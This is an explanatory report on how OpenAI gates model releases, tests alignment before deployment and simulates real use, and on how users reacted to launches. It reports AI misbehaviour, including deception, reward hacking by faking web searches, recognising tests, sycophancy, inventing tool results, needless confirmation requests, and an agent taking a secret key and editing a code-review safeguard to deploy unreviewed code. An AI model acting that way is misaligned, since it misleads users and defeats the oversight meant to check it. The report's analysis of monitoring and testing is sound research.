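On 18 November, the day after releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI described its release process in *Managing frontier AI risk* and reported that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. During research, it keeps models in sandboxes. Once employees start using a model, it tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely, and after public release it guards against misuse and misbehaviour on a large scale. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, and its systems automatically stop the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A separate mechanism can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

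A 35-second limit on how long OpenAI can take to stop a model is precise enough for staff to test, but it doesn't help them decide how much deception is too much.

On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, they would write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about a system's risks, as engineers do in aviation and nuclear power. A model can pass a test with a low enough deception score, but a safety case would also require the developer to explain why anyone should trust the test. OpenAI called this an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in other fields.

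OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and loosen the limits as people become more capable and more confident in the systems' safety. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. OpenAI wants the first check to test how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary. The company has not specified the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass the check.

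OpenAI would use perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. The measure could help show when a model has become powerful enough to need closer scrutiny, but it is a poor guide to honesty. Two models with the same pre-training can behave very differently after post-training, so perplexity alone might not have distinguished GPT-6.1 Astra from its better-behaved predecessor. The proposal also would not help the small firm that wants fewer replacements, because it concerns how capable models may become, not how often companies replace them.

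### Which flaws the bar covers

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly for deception, then released GPT-6.2 Astra although it scored worse than GPT-6 Astra on Blocker Deception, a test of whether a model admits that an obstacle stopped its work. GPT-6.2 Astra's decline may have been smaller than GPT-6.1 Astra's, or OpenAI may weigh all its alignment tests together and accept one poor result. Overstepping may have been the decisive fault in September. OpenAI may also have lowered its bar after missing the October release. Without a published pass mark and comparable scores for all three models, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI applied the same bar to both models.

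Being unpleasant to work with does not seem to be much of a reason to hold a model back. The governance framework that OpenAI published in May covers risks such as hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but a confusing summary falls under none of these. After the GPT-4o update of 2025, OpenAI promised to block launches over poor behaviour, yet it released GPT-6.2 Astra while Altman admitted that the company had more to do to make its models nice to work with.

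There are good reasons to leave a model's manner out of the bar. Users disagree about it, and a curt answer that annoys one person saves another person time. The company may also be able to improve the model's manner by changing the model's instructions, in which case holding the model back would keep it from everyone over a temporary flaw.

Some flaws are more serious because they prevent users from supervising the model. Someone who cannot follow an agent's summary will struggle to notice that the agent has gone beyond its task, even if the summary is true. A sensible bar would therefore cover lasting flaws that stop users from checking or undoing a model's work, whether or not those flaws involve dishonesty. Such a bar could block a release over an unreadable account of database changes, but not over a stiff tone in emails.

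### What a bar costs and how it can fail

The most obvious objection is that delay withholds benefits. GPT-6.1 Astra wrote better than its predecessors, and confusing summaries were among the main complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra. By holding a model back for deception and overstepping, OpenAI may have denied users the clearer writing they wanted.

Supporters of a bar can reply that the delay was short. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra in October, users would have had it for between 17 and 47 days before GPT-6.2 Astra arrived, and they had GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. Users therefore lose less from a skipped model when releases are frequent. They would lose much more if the next model failed too, or if the company released only one a year.

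Critics also object that a bar encourages a laboratory to train for the test. If release depends on a deception score, the laboratory will adjust the model until it passes, and the model may learn to behave well only in situations that resemble the test. A laboratory can also weaken a bar without training for the test, by submitting models repeatedly. Suppose a test wrongly passes a bad model 10% of the time. If the laboratory submits ten bad versions and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

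To limit this, a laboratory can keep some tests away from the people who train the model, write new ones often, and count every failed attempt when deciding whether the model passes. It can also look for evidence outside the final test. Since August, OpenAI has required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, including from the model's written reasoning, which is not always an accurate guide to its aims. According to Forlini, Pachocki acknowledged the risk that models would learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning, and said OpenAI had designed its training to reduce this risk.

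A laboratory that holds back alone may lose ground to its rivals. Reece thought that Anthropic's Opus 5.5, with its low price and strong performance, had already drawn people away from OpenAI, and that the loss of GPT-6.1 would disappoint some of them. That is one developer's impression, and OpenAI released a new flagship seven weeks later. Still, OpenAI's own rules account for competitive pressure. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only if the change did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm and OpenAI's safeguards remained more protective than the rival's.

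If every laboratory faced the same bar, none would fall behind by respecting it. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed combining collective action by laboratories with government measures to change incentives and make monitoring easier. Government involvement matters because a laboratory that secretly ignored a voluntary agreement could overtake those that kept to it. An agreement would therefore need inspectors whom rival companies trust and someone with the authority to stop a company that fails an inspection.

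## How well tests before release predict behaviour in use

A bar for release helps only if tests can predict how a model will behave in public use. OpenAI's tests failed to do this for an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The company rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, and users immediately complained that the model had begun to flatter them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that one user jokingly proposed opening a cafe that served soggy cereal, and ChatGPT answered that the idea "has potential". Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. In the updated model it also included validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

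### How the GPT-4o update passed

OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, which score replies on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update, the company added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and the update's other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

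Sycophancy was already a known risk. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 Anthropic study of preference models, which learn to predict the replies people will like. These models often scored well-written flattery above a more accurate answer. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o, but OpenAI's release process did not include such a test.

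The existing tests gave good results. The model generally scored well on fixed sets of prompts, including those meant to test its behaviour, and passed the safety tests, which mostly dealt with harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, people preferred this version's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. Staff called this version HH.

Only the experts who tried the model by hand had doubts. OpenAI wrote that some of them thought it "felt" slightly off, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. Employees remembered a clearer warning. They told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate users and had opened a discussion channel about sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI relied on the numbers over people's impressions, which it later described as "the wrong call".

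Willison (2025) took OpenAI's account as more evidence that the whole AI industry runs on "vibes". In this case, OpenAI overruled its experts' unease about the model, and the experts were right. But one case does not show how much weight to give such unease. A company would also need to know how often its experts dislike a model that users go on to accept.

The A/B test correctly showed that people liked HH's replies when they first saw them. A larger test would only have measured that first reaction more precisely. A comment quoted by Fortune suggested that flattering answers probably win side-by-side comparisons, but that users hate flattery when it is everywhere. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, OpenAI likewise blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

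On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's instructions, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. The rollback removed the worst of the flattery, but the restored version, which dated from late March and was used by hundreds of millions of people, was also sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

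### Which promised changes OpenAI made

OpenAI promised tests for sycophancy and delivered them within four months. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a grader that scored replies for sycophancy in conversations resembling real use. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052 (lower is better), a fall of 64%. This test on fixed prompts came close to predicting behaviour in use. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

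OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, so a good result on a similar test was expected. The measurement on real traffic is more persuasive, if the grader's scores match what users consider flattery. OpenAI explained in the card that retraining was necessary because instructions are easy to change but affect a model's replies less than post-training does. By that account, the Sunday-night instructions limited the flattery but did not remove the underlying flaw.

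OpenAI later added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models, as described in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. Users can now choose among several personalities for ChatGPT, as OpenAI had promised in April 2025. It had also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. The *ChatGPT release notes* announce an incremental update to GPT-6 Pro and list three improvements, which fulfils at least the promise to announce updates.

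OpenAI at least partly kept its promise to block launches over poor behaviour when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. There is no clear public confirmation that it introduced its planned "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try some models and report on them before launch. Outsiders cannot check whether it has kept its promise to give more weight to expert testers, because they do not see the discussions that precede a release.

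### Why a good score can mislead

A laboratory can test only for faults that someone has thought of. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, introduced a fault that probably nobody would have anticipated. It used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

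Even a test aimed at the right fault may be a poor guide to how often users will meet it. OpenAI's system cards report results on Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations that had led earlier models to misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), whose lead researchers all work at OpenAI, compares those results with what happened in ChatGPT. On extremist content, the test found no failures in any of four successive models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, but their failure rates in real use were 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000 replies. For help with non-violent crime, the failure rate on the test fell from 7.7% to zero between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while the rate in real use fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000.

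Models can also recognise tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether complete transcripts came from tests or from real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests and 5.4% of real conversations. The tests were often recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it while working, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning. The model wrote that it might be in an alignment test in 1.2% of samples from one group of such tests, 26.8% from another, and 0.018% from real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, warned that this awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests.

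Training can make a model more likely to recognise that it is being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about work with OpenAI's models, the speaker described a reinforcement learning run in which test recognition rose from 2% early in the run to 20.6% late in the run. Some of the training meant to improve alignment at least doubled test recognition. The same training may therefore improve a model's behaviour and make tests of that behaviour less informative.

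By September 2026, models' awareness of being tested was limiting what outside testers could conclude. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model voiced awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples at maximum effort. Apollo found little misbehaviour, but considered this weak evidence about the model's alignment because of that awareness and the short testing period.

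Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The model often considered that the setting might be simulated, and sometimes noticed real errors in the simulation. If it attacked only because it had worked out that the targets were fake, the 60 runs are weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. The institute was still investigating this.

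### How deployment simulation works

Deployment simulation is OpenAI's attempt to reduce all three problems at once. Testers reuse conversations people have already had instead of writing prompts. Williams and colleagues describe the method in five steps.

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the model now in use. In each one, pick a message from the user, keep everything up to and including it, and delete the rest.
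2. Give the unfinished conversation to the unreleased model, which writes the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
4. Add any important new kinds to the list, fix the instructions that a grading model will follow for each kind, and count how often each occurs.
5. If the company releases the model, apply the same graders to its real conversations and compare the two sets of rates.

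The researchers call the new model X and the old one Y, and write X→Y when X replies to conversations that began with Y. r(X→Y) is the share of these simulated replies that show a particular misbehaviour, and r(X) is the share of replies that show it in real use after X comes out. They forecast that r(X) will equal r(X→Y).

Suppose GPT-5.4 continues 200,000 unfinished conversations from GPT-5.2, and the grader finds an invented search result in 40 of its replies. Then r(5.4→5.2) is 20 per 100,000, and the company should expect about the same rate after release.

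When a laboratory tests a model by replaying real conversations, it can look for more faults by replaying more of them, so part of the coverage problem becomes a matter of computing power. The prompts are as varied as real use because they come from it. They also contain fewer clues that the model is being tested. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

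### How the forecasts turned out

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of behaviour, eleven of which involved harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging delusions. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished work that the model had not done.

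The studies of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 covered releases whose outcomes OpenAI already had. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until 21 April, so the researchers could not adjust the April forecasts to fit them. However, OpenAI did not have the April forecasts when it decided to release the model.

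The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Among the kinds of harmful content that Challenging Prompts also covered, there were 13 cases across three releases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremist content, where its score stayed at zero. With smaller changes included, the simulation's lead narrows to 20 of 27 cases against 16.

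The forecast rates also correlated strongly with the real ones across 60 pairs, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1 to 10 counts the same as a rise from 10 to 100. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

A high correlation between forecast and true rates is weak evidence of an accurate forecast, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. The correlation would be a perfect 1 even if every forecast were exactly half the true rate. Calculated from the rates published for GPT-5.4, the simulation's correlation is about 0.88, and reusing GPT-5.2's real rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

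The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies, from Williams and colleagues.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
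| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Before seeing the outcomes, the researchers predicted that the simulation would be more accurate than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it did not do better overall, and its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time.

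The scoring rule gives more weight to errors on common behaviours, so a few rows of the table largely determined the result. The simulation correctly predicted that false claims about tools would triple, while the simple assumption did not. The simulation lost that advantage because it also predicted that invented facts would halve, and they became more common.

The simulation was closer than an assumption of no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. This is an argument for the method, because laboratories worry mainly about large changes, which cannot be predicted by assuming no change. But before release nobody knows which rates are about to change, so a laboratory has to act on all 20 forecasts without knowing which to trust.

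The simulation predicted rates better than Challenging Prompts did (p = 0.047). The researchers do not treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. The correction made Challenging Prompts stronger and raised the p-value from 0.006. The March forecasts, the only ones made before release, did not clearly beat either rival method.

### Why the calculator hacking forecast failed

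GPT-5.2 used its browser as a calculator in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted that this rate would fall by about 85% to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate more than tripled to 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. In 700,000 replies, OpenAI would have expected about 12 cases but seen about 246.

Such an error can arise because people had different conversations with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-5.2, or because the simulation ran the model differently from the real product. To separate these causes, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release, which gives r(5.4→5.4). Any gap between this and the real rate for GPT-5.4 must come from the simulated set-up, because the model and the source of the conversations are the same. Any gap between r(5.4→5.4) and r(5.4→5.2) comes from the change in conversations.

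The set-up caused most of the gap between forecast and outcome in the largest errors. The researchers calculated that with a perfectly realistic set-up, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5, so the set-up accounts for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking error. They suspect the main cause was that the software used to generate replies differed from ChatGPT's. A fault involving the browser tool would plausibly be especially sensitive to such differences. The researchers say they have since fixed the problem, but they have not yet published another full set of forecasts and outcomes to show that the repair worked.

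The same comparison could help to separate transient flaws from lasting ones. If a model misbehaves in the product but not when it answers the same conversations in another set-up, something in the serving, tools or instructions is contributing, so at least part of the flaw may be transient. Williams and colleagues also found that rates of misbehaviour often changed more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks, and people may have used it differently too, so a rise in misbehaviour after a release is not always due to the new model.

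Calculator hacking was also the method's best success at finding a new fault. The automated audit of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have caught it before release if OpenAI had been running the audit then. This is encouraging, but the fault was fairly common, and it was the only new one the researchers knew of in the whole period.

### Simulating coding agents

A coding agent is harder to simulate than a chatbot because it acts on files and services that change. Testers can't run an unreleased model on the live systems, since it might do the damage they are trying to predict. OpenAI instead uses another language model to simulate the tools. When the agent asks to read a file or run a command, the simulator generates a plausible response, using a copy of the code from the time of the original job and a record of what happened in that job.

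Williams and colleagues tested how realistic the simulation was on about 120,000 internal Codex jobs. They showed a judging model one real and one simulated continuation and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra resources. When the simulator had the code, the original record, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the judge was wrong 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

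In the Codex simulation for GPT-6 Astra's system card, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote a new final turn for 54,218 past tasks by OpenAI's employees. A monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. It gave Astra 34 serious flags at level 3 (0.063% of tasks) and Sol 73 (0.135%). It gave neither model a level 4.

An average can hide behaviour like that in the 34 cases. In one, an employee asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it edited a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code into production, then tried to deploy unreviewed code. Astra also searched for credentials more often than Sol, although it received fewer flags than Sol overall.

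The simulation was less convincing here than in the earlier study. The judge mistook Astra's simulated work for real work 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the earlier study. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so awareness expressed in the reasoning does not explain Astra's advantage.

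Unvoiced suspicion might still help explain the fall in flags, since OpenAI found Astra better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. The monitor relied on that reasoning to detect misbehaviour, so some of the fall could reflect misbehaviour that it missed. The card doesn't estimate how much.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, points out that Astra's gains were largest in OpenAI's most artificial tests. In one of these, Sol followed improper instructions left by other agents on a message board in 52% of runs, and Astra never did. In realistic workplace tests, with the instructions users get by default, the rate of bad outcomes fell from 8.0% to 3.0%. The simulation also showed a fall of about half, which is probably a better guide to what users should expect than a fall to zero.

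OpenAI presents the Codex result as evidence about internal use, since its employees' work differs from its customers'. Even so, an internal simulation revealed GPT-5.6 Sol's overreach before customers lost files because of it.

### Using public conversations

Outside researchers cannot replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use public ones. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free access to older OpenAI models in exchange for sharing what they wrote. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had five newer OpenAI models reply to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the results with real use.

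The old WildChat conversations were more useful for forecasting than their age would suggest. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from WildChat for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more in a given way, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

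Public data is much less useful for predicting how agents behave. Six of the tracked behaviours, including false claims about tools and about finished work, are closely tied to tool use. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large for these six as for the rest. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting, so the data contains little that resembles a long coding job.

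Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four laboratories. For the 11 models that also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's automated test for serious misalignment, the two methods produced almost identical rankings. Both methods may be detecting a general tendency to misbehave. Alternatively, Petri's scores may depend mostly on ordinary faults, such as invented facts, in which case we can infer little from the agreement about rare and dangerous behaviour. The WildChat comparison used an OpenAI model as the judge, which may have favoured OpenAI's models, though replacing it with another OpenAI model hardly changed the ranking.

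### What the simulation leaves out

The ChatGPT forecasts cover only part of what people do with OpenAI's models. Williams and colleagues left out ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, API and Codex traffic, temporary chats, conversations with attached files (such as a request to summarise an uploaded contract), and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also began measuring GPT-5.4's real behaviour seven days after its release, so their comparison misses the week when users first complain about a new model.

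Each simulation produces a single reply. If a model gradually falls into a loop over 30 exchanges, the simulation may not show it, because the old model wrote all the earlier replies. The researchers tried simulating several exchanges in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement, but the 20 behaviours they were forecasting do not include loops.

OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurs once in ten million messages would probably not appear in a simulation of a million conversations, but a product that sends 100 million replies a day would produce it about ten times a day. Laboratories therefore still need tests that deliberately provoke rare and dangerous behaviour.

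The graders check only for what they are instructed to find, which is the larger gap for ordinary users. None of the 20 behaviours covers clear writing, good judgement about what the user wants, or everyday flattery. The audit for new faults covers only misalignment, which probably would not include a confusing but honest summary. OpenAI could therefore have forecast all 20 behaviours well and still learned little about the loops and unreadable summaries that testers reported in GPT-6.2 Astra.

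This limit comes more from the list than from the method, which OpenAI says could forecast any property of a model's replies. The list already includes one irritating habit, asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task. The simulation forecast that GPT-5.4 would do this about half as often as GPT-5.2, and the actual rate fell by about 60%.

Assessing whether an agent writes clearly would need a more elaborate grader. A laboratory could give a second model only the agent's closing summary, ask it which files had changed and why, and check its answers against the actual changes. The laboratory would also have to test the same summaries on people, because a language model may understand a paragraph that a tired programmer cannot follow.

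## How first reactions form and what happens to trust afterwards

If a company doesn't test a model's summaries on tired programmers before release, it will get their feedback afterwards. In August 2025, many ChatGPT users turned against GPT-5 on the day it launched, and OpenAI reversed part of the launch the next day. How much weight a company should give such early reactions depends partly on who has them and how they form.

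### How a verdict forms in the first days

People with early access can publish a review on release day, while everyone else is trying the model for the first time. Matt Shumer, who later lost his files to GPT-5.6, had used GPT-5 early and reviewed it favourably. According to the news site VentureBeat, he expected opinion to improve as people learned how to use the model. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* also mentioned praise from early testers. The public disagreed with them almost at once. Early testers do not always praise a model, and their reports on GPT-6.2 Astra were mixed.

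Some of the first examples to circulate showed GPT-5 failing at simple math. VentureBeat described screenshots in which it could not solve 5.9 = x + 5.11 (the answer is 0.79) and botched a proof about whether 8.888… equals 9. Anyone can check such errors in seconds, but judging a working program takes far longer. Axios suggested that GPT-5's main strength, turning an idea into a website or app, was unlikely to produce viral examples. Failures may well spread further than routine successes, but this is conjecture, because these reports don't compare how often people shared each. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, so even if only one in a million saw an embarrassing error, 700 people could post about it.

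There is better evidence that expectations matter. Altman had promised even free users the equivalent of PhD-level intelligence, and a wrong sum looks worse after a promise like that. Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, said people were upset because each earlier GPT had been a massive jump and this one was not. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026), the largest study of reactions to releases, found that complaints about GPT-5 failing to live up to its hype rose by 8.8 percentage points on Reddit. This is consistent with expectations shaping reactions but does not prove it. A proper test would give people the same model with different promises.

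VentureBeat gauged the mood partly from a poll on X with 172 votes. A small number of people also write a large share of the posts. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts about the loss of GPT-4o, which came from just 381 accounts. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten each. The most frequent posters probably also use ChatGPT more than most people, but neither study measured that.

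People with a keen interest in a product can still be critical of it. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that 36.7% of posts about Anthropic's models were negative in communities devoted to Claude, compared with 28.7% elsewhere on Reddit.

### The GPT-5 launch

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 as the new default in ChatGPT. It combined quick models and models that reasoned for longer with a router, which is software that decides which model should answer each request. Altman had called the old menu of models a "very confusing mess", and many people had never used it. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that these people had stayed on the year-old GPT-4o and missed the improvements made since its release.

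On the same day, OpenAI began removing eight older models from ChatGPT without notifying users, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. The old models disappeared from each account as soon as it received GPT-5, and existing conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Developers could still use the old models through the API.

For part of launch day, the router failed to send hard questions to the reasoning models, which Altman said made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". The flaw was transient, but ChatGPT did not make clear which model had answered, so users who got a poor reply could not tell whether the router was broken or the model was weak. Even a working router makes a product less predictable, because similar questions may go to different models. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected that the router sometimes split one request between models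 whose answers contradicted each other, though he told Goldman he could not confirm it.

Users complained that GPT-5 lacked GPT-4o's personality, gave short replies, failed at tasks the old models could do and reached its usage limits too soon, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025). Some users could no longer work the way they had, and others felt a personal loss. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes by a user who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

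Altman took questions on Reddit on 8 August, and the thread filled with complaints. That day he announced that the router was working again and that Plus subscribers would get double the usage limits and could keep GPT-4o. He also said OpenAI would make it clearer which model was answering. He admitted that the launch had been "a little more bumpy than we hoped for", in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced. He later called it "a mistake" to suddenly remove the models that people relied on for work.

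By 13 August, OpenAI had restored GPT-4o to the menu for all paying users, but not for free users, and added a setting that brought back o3 and GPT-4.1. TechRadar's *GPT-4o and older LLMs restored for paid ChatGPT users* reported that users could override the router by choosing "Fast" or "Thinking". Paying subscribers could send 3,000 messages a week to the reasoning version. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported that OpenAI also planned to make GPT-5's personality warmer, but less divisive than GPT-4o's. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed GPT-4o again.

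OpenAI's repairs dealt with two separate complaints. Fixing the router and raising the limits improved people's experience of GPT-5, while bringing back GPT-4o restored a choice without changing GPT-5. A novelist halfway through a book with GPT-4o could resent losing it even if GPT-5 wrote better. Someone who got a wrong sum from GPT-5 had a complaint regardless of which other models were available. Many people had both complaints. Since OpenAI made all these changes within a week, the public record does not show how much each one calmed people down.

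### Reactions to other releases

The GPT-5 launch was unusual. Rahimzadeh and colleagues collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit communities, written between October 2022 and December 2025. They used a language model to identify which AI models each post named and to classify the poster's attitude as positive, neutral or negative. On a sample of 150 posts, its output matched the majority judgment of three human readers 82% of the time. For each release, they compared posts about that company's models over equal periods before and after, 46 days each for OpenAI and 55 for Anthropic. They used only posts that named a single model, which probably excluded many direct comparisons of GPT-5 with GPT-4o.

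They also sorted posts by theme. The software generated themes from each batch of posts, and a post could match only the themes from its own batch, so some apparent changes in theme may be the same complaints under different labels.

The four words in the study's title (expectation, backlash, recovery and excitement) describe different releases, not stages that every release goes through. The table gives changes in percentage points for the releases that fit these words and for two that fit none of them.

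| Release | Pattern | Positive posts | Negative posts | What people discussed more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Expectation | −1.8 | +1.6 | Features shown at launch but not yet available |
| GPT-5 | Backlash | −3.5 | +10.3 | Worse performance, hype, removed features |
| GPT-5.1 | Recovery | +3.1 | −4.3 | Technical faults, refusals |
| Claude 4 | Excitement | +5.3 | −10.5 | Coding and automation |
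| Claude 4.1 | None of the four | −0.5 | +6.4 | Declining quality, inconsistent behaviour |
| DeepSeek R1 | None of the four | −8.1 | +16.0 | Errors, downtime, censorship |

The changes for GPT-4o are small enough to be chance, but the subject of the posts shifted. Posts about a gap between expectation and reality rose by 19.4 points, the largest rise of any theme in the study, mostly because OpenAI had demonstrated live voice and video that users could not yet try. With Claude 4, much of the excitement was about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which became publicly available at the same time. DeepSeek R1, from a Chinese laboratory, had the worst reception of all. Many people admired the model but were angry that they could not access it.

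Only 17 of the 35 releases in the study produced a statistically significant change in attitude. Some of the others had too few posts for the researchers to detect a change, but attitudes barely changed after several widely discussed releases, such as Gemini 2.0 and Grok 4.

A long comparison period can also pick up events that have little to do with the release. Much of the bad feeling after Claude 4.1 concerned new weekly usage limits and a bug that Anthropic acknowledged between 28 and 31 August 2025, about three weeks after the model came out.

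The recovery after GPT-5.1 consisted mainly of people complaining less about what they had lost with GPT-5. Rahimzadeh and colleagues describe it as de-escalation more than enthusiasm. Posts in their comparison also fell, from 9,106 in the 46 days after GPT-5 to 4,909 in the 46 days after GPT-5.1. If the angriest users had stopped posting, or stopped using ChatGPT, the negative share would have fallen without anybody regaining trust. The study does not follow individuals, so it can't rule this out.

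Anthropic's recovery was more complete. Negative posts rose by 6.4 points after Claude 4.1 and fell by 7.7 after Claude 4.5, ending slightly below where they had started. The two changes can be added together because the 55 days after Claude 4.1 were also the 55 days before Claude 4.5. Either the new model or the end of the bug could explain the recovery.

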